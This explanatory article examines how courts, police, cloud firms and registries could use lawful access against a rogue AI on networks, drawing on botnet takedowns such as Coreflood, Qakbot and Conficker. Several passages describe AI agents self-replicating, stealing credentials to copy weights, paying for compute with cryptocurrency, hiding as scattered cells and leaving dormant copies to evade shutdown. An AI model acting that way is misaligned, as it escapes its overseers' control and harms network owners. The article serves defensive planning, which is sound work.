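# Legitimate access as a defender's advantage against a rogue AI on networks

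## What a rogue AI on networks is and what legitimate access means

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts or runs on computer networks against the will of the people responsible for it. Most research on the danger concerns how to prevent it, by training systems to behave as their developers intend and guarding them closely enough that they cannot escape. A smaller body of work, most of it from 2025 and 2026, examines what people could do once a rogue AI is already running.

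*Legitimate access* is power over machines, accounts or networks that comes from ownership, contract or law, and that its holder can use openly. People trying to stop a rogue AI have this advantage over it. They can openly go to court, call an internet company, close an account, cut the power to a building or pool their computing resources, while the AI has to hide its activity from anyone who would stop it.

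### Models, clouds and botnets

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model by loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which compute a response to each input. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others keep the file on servers they control and sell only access to the model, so a customer's program sends text over the internet and gets text back. An agent is a model connected to ordinary software that lets it take actions as well as answer, such as running commands or signing up for a service.

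Much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computers in their data centres to customers who use them remotely. An access provider, or ISP, connects homes and businesses to the internet and carries their traffic. To use someone's account or machine, a person or program needs a credential, meaning a password, key or digital token.

The nearest precedent for a rogue AI spread over many machines is the botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. The computers receive commands through a command channel, which may consist of servers, domain names or direct links between infected machines. Police, courts and technology companies have long experience breaking up botnets, and their record is the best available evidence of what defenders can do with legitimate access.

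### Rogue AI and loss of control

Governments and researchers more often use the term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition suits a study of catastrophes, but it is less useful for judging the defenders' powers because it excludes an AI that a cloud company could easily stop. The term "rogue AI" applies whether or not control can be regained.

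Loss of control is better understood as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and cites a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research that runs from harmful deviations, through severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, to permanent losses. Legitimate access may determine how far up that scale an incident goes.

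Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which automated systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which the AI works against the response. Breaking the connection between the systems tends to stop an accident, but an adversary adapts, so a countermeasure that worked once may fail days later. The rogue AI discussed here is adversarial in this sense. Words such as "hide" and "evade" describe only its behavior and imply nothing about an inner life, a caution Bollinger and colleagues also give about their own terms.

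### Three places it could run

A rogue AI might never leave its developer's own machines. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. The evidence has gaps because the companies could redact material or withdraw without any announcement. It is also dated, since METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, and in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the AI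 platform Hugging Face. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) points out that when a rogue AI is still on its developer's machines, defenders know where the data centre is and can shut it all down, though at great expense.

They lose that convenience when a copy runs on hardware that no responsible person controls, such as a stranger's hijacked server. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently, and identifies the danger as its spread beyond the developer's infrastructure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-sustaining population of such agents is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown, because nobody has authority over the whole environment. That is true of any single party, but it doesn't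 settle what many parties could do together if each had lawful power over a small part of the environment.

The size of a model's weights helps defenders somewhat. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) takes up about one terabyte. Uploading it would take more than nine days over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, but less than a quarter of an hour over a ten-gigabit line, which is common in data centres. The copy then needs hardware to run on. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the uncompressed weights alone would require thirteen of them. An open-weight model doesn't have to be stolen, because the file is already on public download sites, but it still needs the hardware.

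A rogue AI could also become a paying customer under a false identity, renting powerful machines and loading its own weights onto them. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a much lighter setup, built on OpenClaw, a free software framework for agents. Roughly 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Everything else is public, and the agent relies on a commercial model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself in about a second. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to make a copy of itself, and while she sleeps it uses her credentials to rent a server, transfers its text files and starts the second instance. The same procedure becomes worrying when no owner is paying attention. The essay compares this kind of replication to computer viruses and predicts that it will do far less harm than escaped weights. It also predicts that it will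 happen sooner, because it requires much less skill.

One incident could pass through all three places. In a scenario by Bollinger and colleagues, an agent inside an AI company gets extra computing power through requests that look routine. It then uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud machines, and later pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties. By the time researchers at the company try to isolate it, several outside copies are running. Investigators could trace such an AI to its developer early on, but this would become harder as it acquired its own infrastructure.

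A different problem arises when an institution deliberately installs an AI system that later drifts from what its managers intended. Bollinger and colleagues think this danger is nearer, since it requires no capability that AI systems lack. The institution already has all the access it needs to turn the system off, but it has to recognise that something has gone wrong and then bear the disruption of losing a system it has come to depend on.

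### What it needs, and who lawfully controls each thing

Wherever it runs, a rogue AI needs hardware, an outside network connection, credentials, its weights, and money or someone else to pay. Each of these normally has a lawful controller, and legitimate access can help defenders only if that controller exists, knows what is happening and is willing to act.

| Need | On the developer's machines | On hijacked machines | On rented accounts |
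|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The developer, or the cloud company that houses it | The machine's owner, who may know nothing of it | The cloud company |
| Network path | The developer's network staff | The owner's access provider | The cloud company and the carriers that serve it |
| Credentials | The developer | The people and firms whose credentials the AI stole | The company that opened the account |
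| Money | The developer, through its computing budget | The owner, who pays the bills unawares | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Weights | The developer | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | The cloud company for a stored copy; the model's developer for a hosted model |

If a rogue AI runs in an organisation's own data centre, that organisation has every means of shutting it down. If it runs on hijacked machines, those means are spread among thousands of owners who don't know they have them, and reaching them all is a large part of the work of stopping it. If it runs on a rented account, any of a handful of companies could end the account, but none has an obvious reason to look closely at a paying customer.

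Defenders have limited power to stop a rogue AI by cutting off its money. Card companies can block a card fairly easily, but *Personality Self-Replicators* leaves open how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token, and notes that agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could close the old ones. Some hosting services also have free tiers, so a small agent could run for a while with no money.

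Control over weights is harder to regain than the other kinds of control. A company can reissue a password or reclaim a server, but it cannot recall a file from people who have already copied it. As long as the AI depends on a hosted model, though, the developer keeps the weights and can refuse to run them. Bollinger and colleagues build much of their case on this dependence. They observe that advanced AI reasoning passes through a small number of cloud providers worldwide, and they regard traffic to those providers as the most reliable structural point at which to detect an uncontrolled agent. They base this on 14 expert interviews and a literature review, since they knew of no confirmed incident to test it on, and they rate the feasibility of such monitoring as only medium. The advantage also lasts only as long as no other models are good enough to use. An agent can switch providers, or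 it can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no provider can refuse to run it.

Gruetzemacher draws up a different list of dependencies, covering what an AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The two lists overlap on hardware and the network, both of which need electricity.

Governments own little of this. A state can compel other people to use their access, but it has to know whom to compel and what to ask for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises run by the research organisation RAND in which this problem came up. Participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. They noted that the government would have limited ability to observe the AI and would depend on information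 from the owners and operators of the affected networks. They also wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

### Worn down, or never quite removed

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these powers would achieve against an AI of roughly human ability. Those who play down the threat expect such an AI to survive only at the fringes of society, weakened by repeated countermeasures. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with a small fraction of their hardware. Growth would make it harder to hide, because more copies leave more to detect, and an operation that spends millions of dollars has to fool the police and its suppliers, much as a large criminal organisation does. They argue that it might be hard to stop such an AI from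 stealing, but comparatively easy to stop it from buying computing power with the stolen money. They make an exception for superintelligence. They worry more about misaligned models that companies deliberately deploy in sensitive work with extensive access.

The opposing view is that a rogue AI would need no superhuman ability to survive very well-funded attempts to eliminate it, since insurgencies and hacker networks have survived such attempts. Suitable AI chips are loosely tracked and scattered across many countries, and some of the firms that sell or rent them barely check who the customer is. If the AI ran as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own hardware and security arrangements, investigators who uncovered one would learn little about the others.

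The two positions are closer than they sound. Supporters of the second concede that the world could keep a rogue AI away from most of the chip supply, and they do not claim that it could rival a well-resourced company. Their opponents argue that it would stay small and fall behind, which is compatible with some of it surviving. They disagree about whether what survives would matter. It matters less while the leading companies' models keep pulling ahead, but if governments slowed AI development, a hidden AI might have time to catch up. The reply is that governments that could agree on a slowdown could also agree to keep chips from the hidden AI.

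Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the emergency measures lapse. He therefore treats containment and elimination as separate steps, and wants elimination finished before anyone relaxes containment. Many of the RAND players were more pessimistic and thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, their scenario began with agents already spread throughout the world's digital infrastructure, so it provides little evidence about whether defenders could have prevented that spread. Legitimate access may well keep a rogue AI small but still fail to remove it, so its value for containment and for elimination should be assessed separately.

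### Three tests of a defender's power

How well each power would work against a rogue AI depends on whether someone must find the AI first, whether the power takes effect faster than the AI can move, and whether it relies on the AI making a mistake that a capable one could avoid.

Defenders have to find a rogue AI before they can use most of their powers against it. A cloud company can close any account once it knows which one to close, but a light agent on a rented server uses few resources and resembles any other web application that sends queries to a language model. Defenders also need to know who is behind an attack. The RAND players wanted to know this before choosing a response, because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Defenders can use a few powers without finding the AI first. For example, a developer can stop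 all the agents that rely on a hosted model by withdrawing it from every customer, though this also stops everyone else's work with the model.

Human intruders usually conduct a campaign over weeks or months, but Bollinger and colleagues expect that an AI could acquire resources in hours. A power that takes a week of paperwork to use may still help against an AI that cannot easily relocate, for example because it needs a large block of scarce chips. A week is far too long against an agent made of a few text files. Even an instant response fails if the AI placed copies elsewhere before anyone noticed it.

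Reliance on mistakes is the hardest of the three to judge from past cases, because criminals are often careless. They reuse a password or log in once from home. Bollinger and colleagues already give little weight to activity at a pace no human could sustain as a sign of an AI agent, since the agent can slow down. They expect more capable agents to leave fewer traces in general. But even a careful AI has to run on a machine in some building, and whoever controls the electricity there can cut the power without waiting for the AI to make a mistake.

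## Court orders to seize servers and clean infected machines

The owner of a hijacked computer can clean it without anyone's permission, but most owners don't know that anything is wrong. Police who want to clean thousands of strangers' machines need permission from a court. Since 2011, American judges have granted that permission for increasingly intrusive operations.

### How an operation runs

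The court papers from the 2023 operation against the Qakbot botnet describe the procedure in detail. Criminals used Qakbot to install ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. By the time the Justice Department (2023) applied for a warrant, the FBI had gained access to computers used by the botnet's administrators. It had the botnet's encryption keys and the IP addresses (the numbers that route internet traffic) of hundreds of thousands of infected machines. Only infected machines could communicate successfully with the botnet's servers, so a successful connection was good evidence of infection.

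On 21 August an FBI agent swore to these facts by telephone before a magistrate judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), a guide written for the US Congress, a judge must issue a warrant if there is probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that the items are connected with a crime and are in the place the police want to search. The warrant must also describe the place and the items specifically. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* met this requirement by describing a type of machine, "Computers Infected with Qakbot Malware". Techdirt, in *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software On People's Computers*, objected that the FBI was not limiting its software to machines it already knew to be infected.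 Owners do lose real protection this way, but a warrant restricted to a fixed list of machines would do little against something that is still spreading.

The operation began on 25 August. Qakbot's administrators sent their orders through relays, some of which were infected computers. The FBI used the botnet's own commands and keys to make these computers install a replacement module with a new encryption key, which locked the administrators out. It then had them pass all traffic to an FBI server. Ordinary infected machines checked in for orders every one to four minutes, and at their next check-in the FBI server instructed them to download an uninstaller.

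Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the United States and six European partners also seized more than 50 servers. In a separate application, the Justice Department (2023) sought information from a hosting company about the servers and virtual machines it hosted at particular IP addresses.

Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners of the machines afterwards, but a judge can allow a delay, generally of up to 30 days. In the Qakbot case, the FBI asked for the full 30 days because early notice would probably reach Qakbot's administrators, who could then destroy evidence or flee. The FBI's server recorded the address of each machine that checked in so that the owners could eventually learn what had happened. In other cases, the FBI has posted a public notice on its website or asked internet providers to notify the owners.

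The botnet had existed since 2007, and agents began work on it four days after they applied for the judge's approval, so the approval took very little of the total time. Most of the delay in such cases comes earlier, while investigators learn how the network operates and find a way into it.

### Rule 41 and the civil route

Before December 2016, an operation like this would have been much harder to authorise. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, generally limited magistrate judges to property in their own districts. In 2013 the Justice Department argued that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in all 94 federal districts, and that coordinating that many simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice.

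The amended rule, 41(b)(6)(B), lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers across the country if the investigation concerns a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the federal computer crime law and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. Section 1030(a)(5) covers several acts that damage computers connected to the internet, where "damage" means any impairment of a system's integrity or availability. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes a second power in the same amendment, which lets a judge authorise a remote search when someone has used technology to conceal a machine's location. Police generally have 14 days to carry out a warrant, after which they must apply again.

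The rule allows officers to "seize or copy" electronic information but does not mention deleting it. Prosecutors have therefore treated the malicious software itself as the thing they seize. For Cyclops Blink, a botnet allegedly run by Russian military intelligence, they argued that the software on its control devices was both evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it. They obtained permission to copy and then remove the software.

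Civil lawsuits are another route. Federal prosecutors can sue to stop continuing fraud or illegal interception of communications, and a court can issue a restraining order before any trial. In 2014 they used this power against the Gameover Zeus botnet, and the court ordered internet domain registries to block the domain names used to control it. Private companies can also sue, without waiting for a prosecutor to act. In 2020 Microsoft obtained a preliminary injunction against the Trickbot botnet, relying on the computer crime law (which also permits civil suits), intellectual property law and several tort claims.

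### From a stop command to mass removal

In 2011, prosecutors used a civil lawsuit against Coreflood, a botnet that recorded what victims typed in order to steal their banking details. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that it had infected some 378,000 PCs by 2008. The Justice Department announced in *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* that prosecutors had combined a civil complaint with criminal seizure warrants and a temporary restraining order. They sued thirteen unknown people as "John Does" and served the papers by email. The government seized five command servers and numerous domain names, then set up substitute servers that sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running Coreflood. The program tried to start again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep resending the command. The FBI planned to uninstall Coreflood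 only for identified victims who gave written consent.

Ten days later the number of daily signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Nobody was sending the stop command abroad, so the command can explain only part of the decline. Coreflood also couldn't update itself without its servers, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. The command still helped some victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and its staff could investigate calmly because the program had already stopped sending out data.

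The method also depended on Coreflood's age. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that Coreflood, unlike many newer botnets, did not check whether a command really came from its controllers.

By 2021 the FBI no longer waited for consent. That January, foreign police with access to the Emotet botnet's servers replaced a file on one of them with their own. Infected machines downloaded it as a routine update, and it changed their encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers with one that police controlled. In the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an FBI agent explained that the Americans wanted a warrant only in case a court regarded them as partners in the foreign operation.

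In April the FBI removed web shells from servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers had exploited flaws in Exchange to install these small scripts, which let them control a server remotely. The FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete it. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stressed that the owners had neither agreed to this nor known about it. The Justice Department said the FBI was trying to notify the owners by email, through their internet providers if necessary.

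American authorities have used remote removal against foreign spies as well as criminals. Krebs on Security noted that in May 2023 the Justice Department removed Snake, a program tied to Russian intelligence agencies, from computers around the world. Another operation, which ended in January 2025, targeted PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal information from computers in many countries. Courthouse News reported that the French security company Sekoia found the hackers' control server in September 2023 and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX could delete itself on command, so the police sent that command. The Justice Department obtained nine successive warrants for the American machines.

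The Gootloader operation of November 2026 targeted the servers that spread the infection, including hacked WordPress sites. US authorities removed the malware from these servers and seized domain names, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with access providers to find and notify victims. Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports the results of the wider operation, in which nine countries took part.

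| Operation | Machines | Time before action | Left undone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Over 2 million infected in all | At least three years after it became widespread | Program stayed on most machines until the owner removed it | Justice Department; Krebs on Security |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million infected worldwide; about 2,000 of 45,000 in the US received the file in the first 25 days | More than three years after it disabled a school district's network | Other malware that Emotet had installed | Justice Department |
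| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | Six weeks after Microsoft announced the attacks | Flaws unpatched; no search for other hacking tools | Justice Department |
| Qakbot, 2023 | 700,000 identified worldwide, 200,000 of them in the US | 16 years after it appeared | Other malware that Qakbot had installed | Justice Department; Krebs on Security |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | 11 months from discovery of the server to the first US warrant | Owners had to guard against reinfection themselves | Justice Department; Courthouse News |
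| Gootloader, 2026 | Over 100 servers cleaned by the US; 681 websites in the wider operation | Eight years after the first infections | Victims' own computers, at least 25,000 since 2018, needed separate cleaning | Justice Department; Otto |

These counts measure different things. The Qakbot figures are for machines the FBI identified; on the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security reported only that "tens of thousands" had been cleaned. Emotet's early figure was low because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file. The FBI said it removed the Exchange shells from as many systems "as it was able to", which leaves open how many it missed.

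The long delays are also poor estimates of how fast a government could move, because they include years in which nobody may have been trying to shut the network down. The Exchange case is a better guide. The flaws were already public and each shell accepted a simple command, but the FBI still took six weeks after the announcement to act. For much of that time it was reasonable to let owners clean their own servers, and thousands did. A government that believed it was facing a rogue AI might not wait for them. It would still need to find the machines and test a way of cleaning them. The Record reported that agents spent months identifying American computers infected with PlugX.

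### What the orders do not reach

An American judge's order has no force over machines in other countries. The Coreflood servers sent the stop command only to computers in the United States, and Estonian authorities seized several older servers at American request. In the PlugX case, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reported that ten countries used Sekoia's technique once a legal framework was in place. Police there sent 59,475 disinfection commands to 5,539 IP addresses.

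A state that refuses to cooperate can protect the people behind a botnet, but it cannot easily stop other countries from cleaning infected machines outside its borders. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices, which hackers at a Beijing company had built for the Chinese state. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the hackers tried to stop the operation and failed. A rogue AI would be harder to disrupt if the hardware it depended on were in an uncooperative country. Gruetzemacher concludes that no single nation could manage a major incident spread across borders without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

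A government that shelters its own hackers may be more willing to help against a rogue AI, because it benefits from the hackers' work but may gain nothing from an AI that nobody controls. In all four RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, the players considered cooperation with China vital once they learned they faced a rogue AI. They wanted a private channel to Beijing in place beforehand, because they would have no time to build one during the crisis.

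Police also risk breaking the machines they are trying to clean. The FBI tested its Qakbot files extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not affect other software. The Exchange command specified the exact location of the file to delete. Such precautions work well when the malicious program is nearly identical on every machine. A rogue AI might install itself differently on each one, for example by embedding itself in software the owner needs, so a removal tool that was safe on one server could damage another.

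Even a successful removal may not last. The FBI left the flaws in Exchange unpatched, so another intruder could have entered the same way. The Emotet and Qakbot files stopped the botnets from installing anything more but did not remove what they had already installed, including ransomware. Both botnets later returned. Seizing domain names has a similar weakness. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (April 2026) reports that more than 100 domains were seized in four years from services that knock websites offline for a fee, but that these services have continued to spread.

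### When there is no human operator

People were behind the software in all these cases, even if the police could not name them. A rogue AI might have nobody behind it, and American law would handle some parts of that situation better than others.

A search warrant doesn't require a defendant. The Qakbot warrant applied to computers, and a similar one could cover machines running a particular AI. A civil suit would be harder because it normally requires someone to sue. "John Doe" is a placeholder for a real person, and a court might be unwilling to issue an injunction if everyone agreed that no such person existed. Emailing the court papers to the AI would mainly warn it. Prosecutors might instead use civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself, but they would still have to connect the property with a crime.

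The most serious obstacle is that there must be a crime. The offence cited in the Emotet application applies to "whoever" knowingly transmits a program or command and intentionally causes damage by doing so. The conspiracy charge requires "two or more persons". Someone who deliberately released the AI to attack computers probably committed the first offence. But if the AI escaped through a developer's carelessness, the developer neither knew nor intended what followed, and the law does not treat the AI as a person who could commit a crime. Without a violation of section 1030(a)(5), investigators can't use the power to search in many districts with one warrant.

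This might matter less at the start of an incident. A warrant requires only probable cause, which is far short of proof, and investigators who discover thousands of hijacked machines will usually have good reason to suspect human criminals. The RAND players learned only in the second half of their exercise that AI agents were responsible. The legal basis would weaken as evidence accumulated that no human was involved, and the need for action might be greatest at that point. Warrants last only 14 days, so investigators would have to return to the judge with what they had learned. Congress could remove the problem by allowing warrants against software that runs on other people's computers without permission, whoever or whatever controls it. The International Cybercrime Prevention Act, a bill from 2021–22, would have made it easier to get injunctions against botnets, but it too depended on a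 violation of section 1030(a)(5).

The rule also fits an AI on hijacked machines better than one on rented servers. Hijacked machines in five districts would meet the geographical condition, but an AI that rented its servers under a false name might not have damaged any computer. Prosecutors would then need an ordinary warrant addressed to the cloud company. This is simpler to execute because a single firm controls the machines, but prosecutors would still have to show evidence of a crime such as fraud.

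Officers who found a model's weights on a hijacked server could follow the reasoning that prosecutors used for Cyclops Blink, treating the weights as a tool of the crime, copying them as evidence and deleting the original. The copy could help investigators understand the AI, which is why the RAND players wanted to capture and study versions of it. But it would also be one more copy of a dangerous file, which police would have to store where nobody could steal or run it. If the AI were a light agent that relied on a hosted model, officers would seize only a few text files and some credentials, and the model would remain with a company that had done nothing wrong.

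It is also unclear who in the government would apply for the orders. The FBI and federal prosecutors handle botnets, joined by the Justice Department's National Security Division when a foreign state is involved. They could use the same procedure against a rogue AI if they recognised it as a crime. Gruetzemacher argues that stronger measures, such as disrupting networks or shutting down data centres, need authorisation at progressively higher levels of government. Somebody would have to decide when court orders were no longer enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report AI risks and potential incidents, and that developers prepare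 fast and flexible containment measures. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. That warning applies to court orders too, because the botnet cases took months to prepare.

Official plans have begun to mention the problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. In February 2025, China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In the United States, CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that the government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to act.

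An application would also need specific evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warning levels, and the fourth includes signs that an AI is strategically concealing its behavior and has caused measurable harm. Such a warning could persuade officials that they had an emergency, but a judge would still want to know which computers the AI was on. The FBI could identify the computers infected with Qakbot only because it had already broken into the botnet.

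## Taking over the channels that carry an attacker's commands

An infected computer in a botnet rarely starts anything new until it receives instructions, so defenders who take over the command channel can make the whole botnet useless to its operator without cleaning any of the machines. They don't have to find the machines first, because the machines keep connecting to the channel and each connection reveals an address. The difficulty of a takeover depends on whether the channel runs through central servers, domain names that the malware generates by formula, or direct links between infected machines.

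### Central servers

In the simplest design, the malware contains the domain name of a command server. An infected machine looks up the name, receives the server's IP address and connects to receive commands. The registrar that sold the name, or the registry that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com, can redirect the name to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. The company that hosts the command server can also disconnect it. Investigators usually want both, because an operator who still controls the name can point it at a new server.

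In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood targets with traffic until the targets failed. Some attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second, and Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. American agents seized domain names, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while police in Canada and Germany pursued the operators.

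The U.S. Department of Justice thanked 20 companies and non-profit groups for their help, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cloudflare, the network carrier Lumen, PayPal and Sony's games division. The department did not explain in its announcement what each contributed, but together they run many of the services that a botnet's operators and victims use. Investigators could openly ask all of them for help, which no covert attacker can do.

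Kimwolf's operators had begun preparing for such a seizure months earlier. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab researchers at a Chinese security company, reports that unknown parties had already taken down the botnet's command domains at least three times. The operators responded by moving to the Ethereum Name Service. CyberScoop explains that this directory sits on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, so investigators cannot go to a registrar to take a name away. *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders*, by Randall, Hardaker and colleagues, describes other malware operators making the same move for the same reason. In February 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of Kimwolf that also had a backup server on Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

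A blockchain name protects only the record that points to a server, and the hosting company can still disconnect the server itself. But the operator can then rent another server and update the record, so defenders must either repeat the seizure or catch the operator. Police may have caught Kimwolf's operator. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in May Canadian authorities arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running it. If the operator were a rogue AI, there might be nobody to arrest, and defenders would have to keep finding servers.

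Operators can also use several channels at once. Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers, used four. Its malware could get instructions from blockchain transactions, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events, or a direct connection to a server. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the security company worked with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation to disrupt all four simultaneously on 26 May 2026. If one had survived, the operators could have used it to restore the others. CrowdStrike does not explain how it dealt with the blockchain entries, which nobody can delete. The calendar was easier to disrupt because Google owns the service and can remove events from it.

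### Generated domain names

A fixed domain name is a major weakness for a botnet because defenders can seize it, so Conficker's author avoided using one. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. Each day it used a formula to generate 250 domain names from the date, and every infected machine tried to contact them all. The author could run the same formula, register one of the names in advance and wait for the machines to contact it. Because the names changed daily, seizing one from the previous day did not cut off the author's commands.

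However, the formula was inside the worm. Researchers who took the program apart could calculate future names just as the author could, register them first and point them at sinkholes. The security firm FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008, but the cost forced it to stop after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. Against Conficker, the company Support Intelligence at first paid for 500 names a day itself, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. In February 2009 several registries agreed to block the names without anyone having to buy them. They joined Microsoft, ICANN, antivirus companies and academics in what became the Conficker Working Group.

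Conficker's author responded within three weeks of the group's public announcement. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recounts that on 4 March investigators discovered a version that would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 domain endings, starting on 1 April. (Microsoft called this version D, but most researchers called it C.) Many of the endings belonged to individual countries. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries. ICANN's staff sent the national registries lists of names to block. Some registries refused to act without a court order, and Piscitello points out that with a new list every day, even one day's delay for a court could hamper the response. Registries also had to make sure that blocking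 a name would not harm a real website already using it.

Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, chosen at random, so an attacker who registered one name would reach 1 percent of the machines that day. With *k* names, the share of machines that try at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99^*k*, so 100 names would reach about 63 percent.

Even a small gap in the defenders' blocking would let an attacker reach many machines. If defenders blocked 99.9 percent of the list, an attacker who registered the 50 remaining names would reach about 40 percent of the machines in a day. If they blocked 99 percent, the 500 remaining names would reach nearly every machine. An attacker could also register just one name a day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses another name for the same worm, estimated that this would reach a third of the machines within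 a month. The formula gives 26 percent if each day's choice is independent. These figures assume ideal conditions for the attacker. In practice, some machines are switched off and defenders may take a name down within hours.

The old version had left defenders even less room for error in one way, because every machine tried all 250 names and could be reached through any one name the defenders failed to block. Despite the blocking, the author got the new version onto nearly a million machines. These machines could also pass updates directly to each other, and some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were meant to distract them from this.

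Most of the people The Rendon Group interviewed still thought the defenders had kept the author from controlling the botnet, though millions of machines stayed infected. Their success is hard to judge because nobody knows what the author wanted. The botnet's only visible use was installing spam software and fake antivirus programs in April 2009, and the review says the author did not seem to have tried very hard. Piscitello concluded that blocking domain names in advance does not scale. An attacker can lengthen the list by changing a number in a program, while defenders have to find and persuade more registries.

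### Why defenders can't issue their own orders

When infected machines start contacting a sinkhole, the obvious next step is to order them to delete the malware. Machines infected with Coreflood obeyed a stop command from the FBI because they never checked who had sent it. Conficker included such a check, and Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, worked out how it operated.

The worm's author had two mathematically related keys, a private one and one included in every copy of the worm. Before releasing a file, the author calculated a short fingerprint of it, encrypted the fingerprint with the private key and attached the result as a signature. An infected machine decrypted the signature with the worm's key, calculated the file's fingerprint itself and discarded the file if the two didn't match. Because the worm's key could only check signatures, defenders who wanted to forge an order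 would have needed either the private key or a second working program with the same fingerprint as a genuine one. Leder and Werner judged both routes practically impossible and stopped pursuing them.

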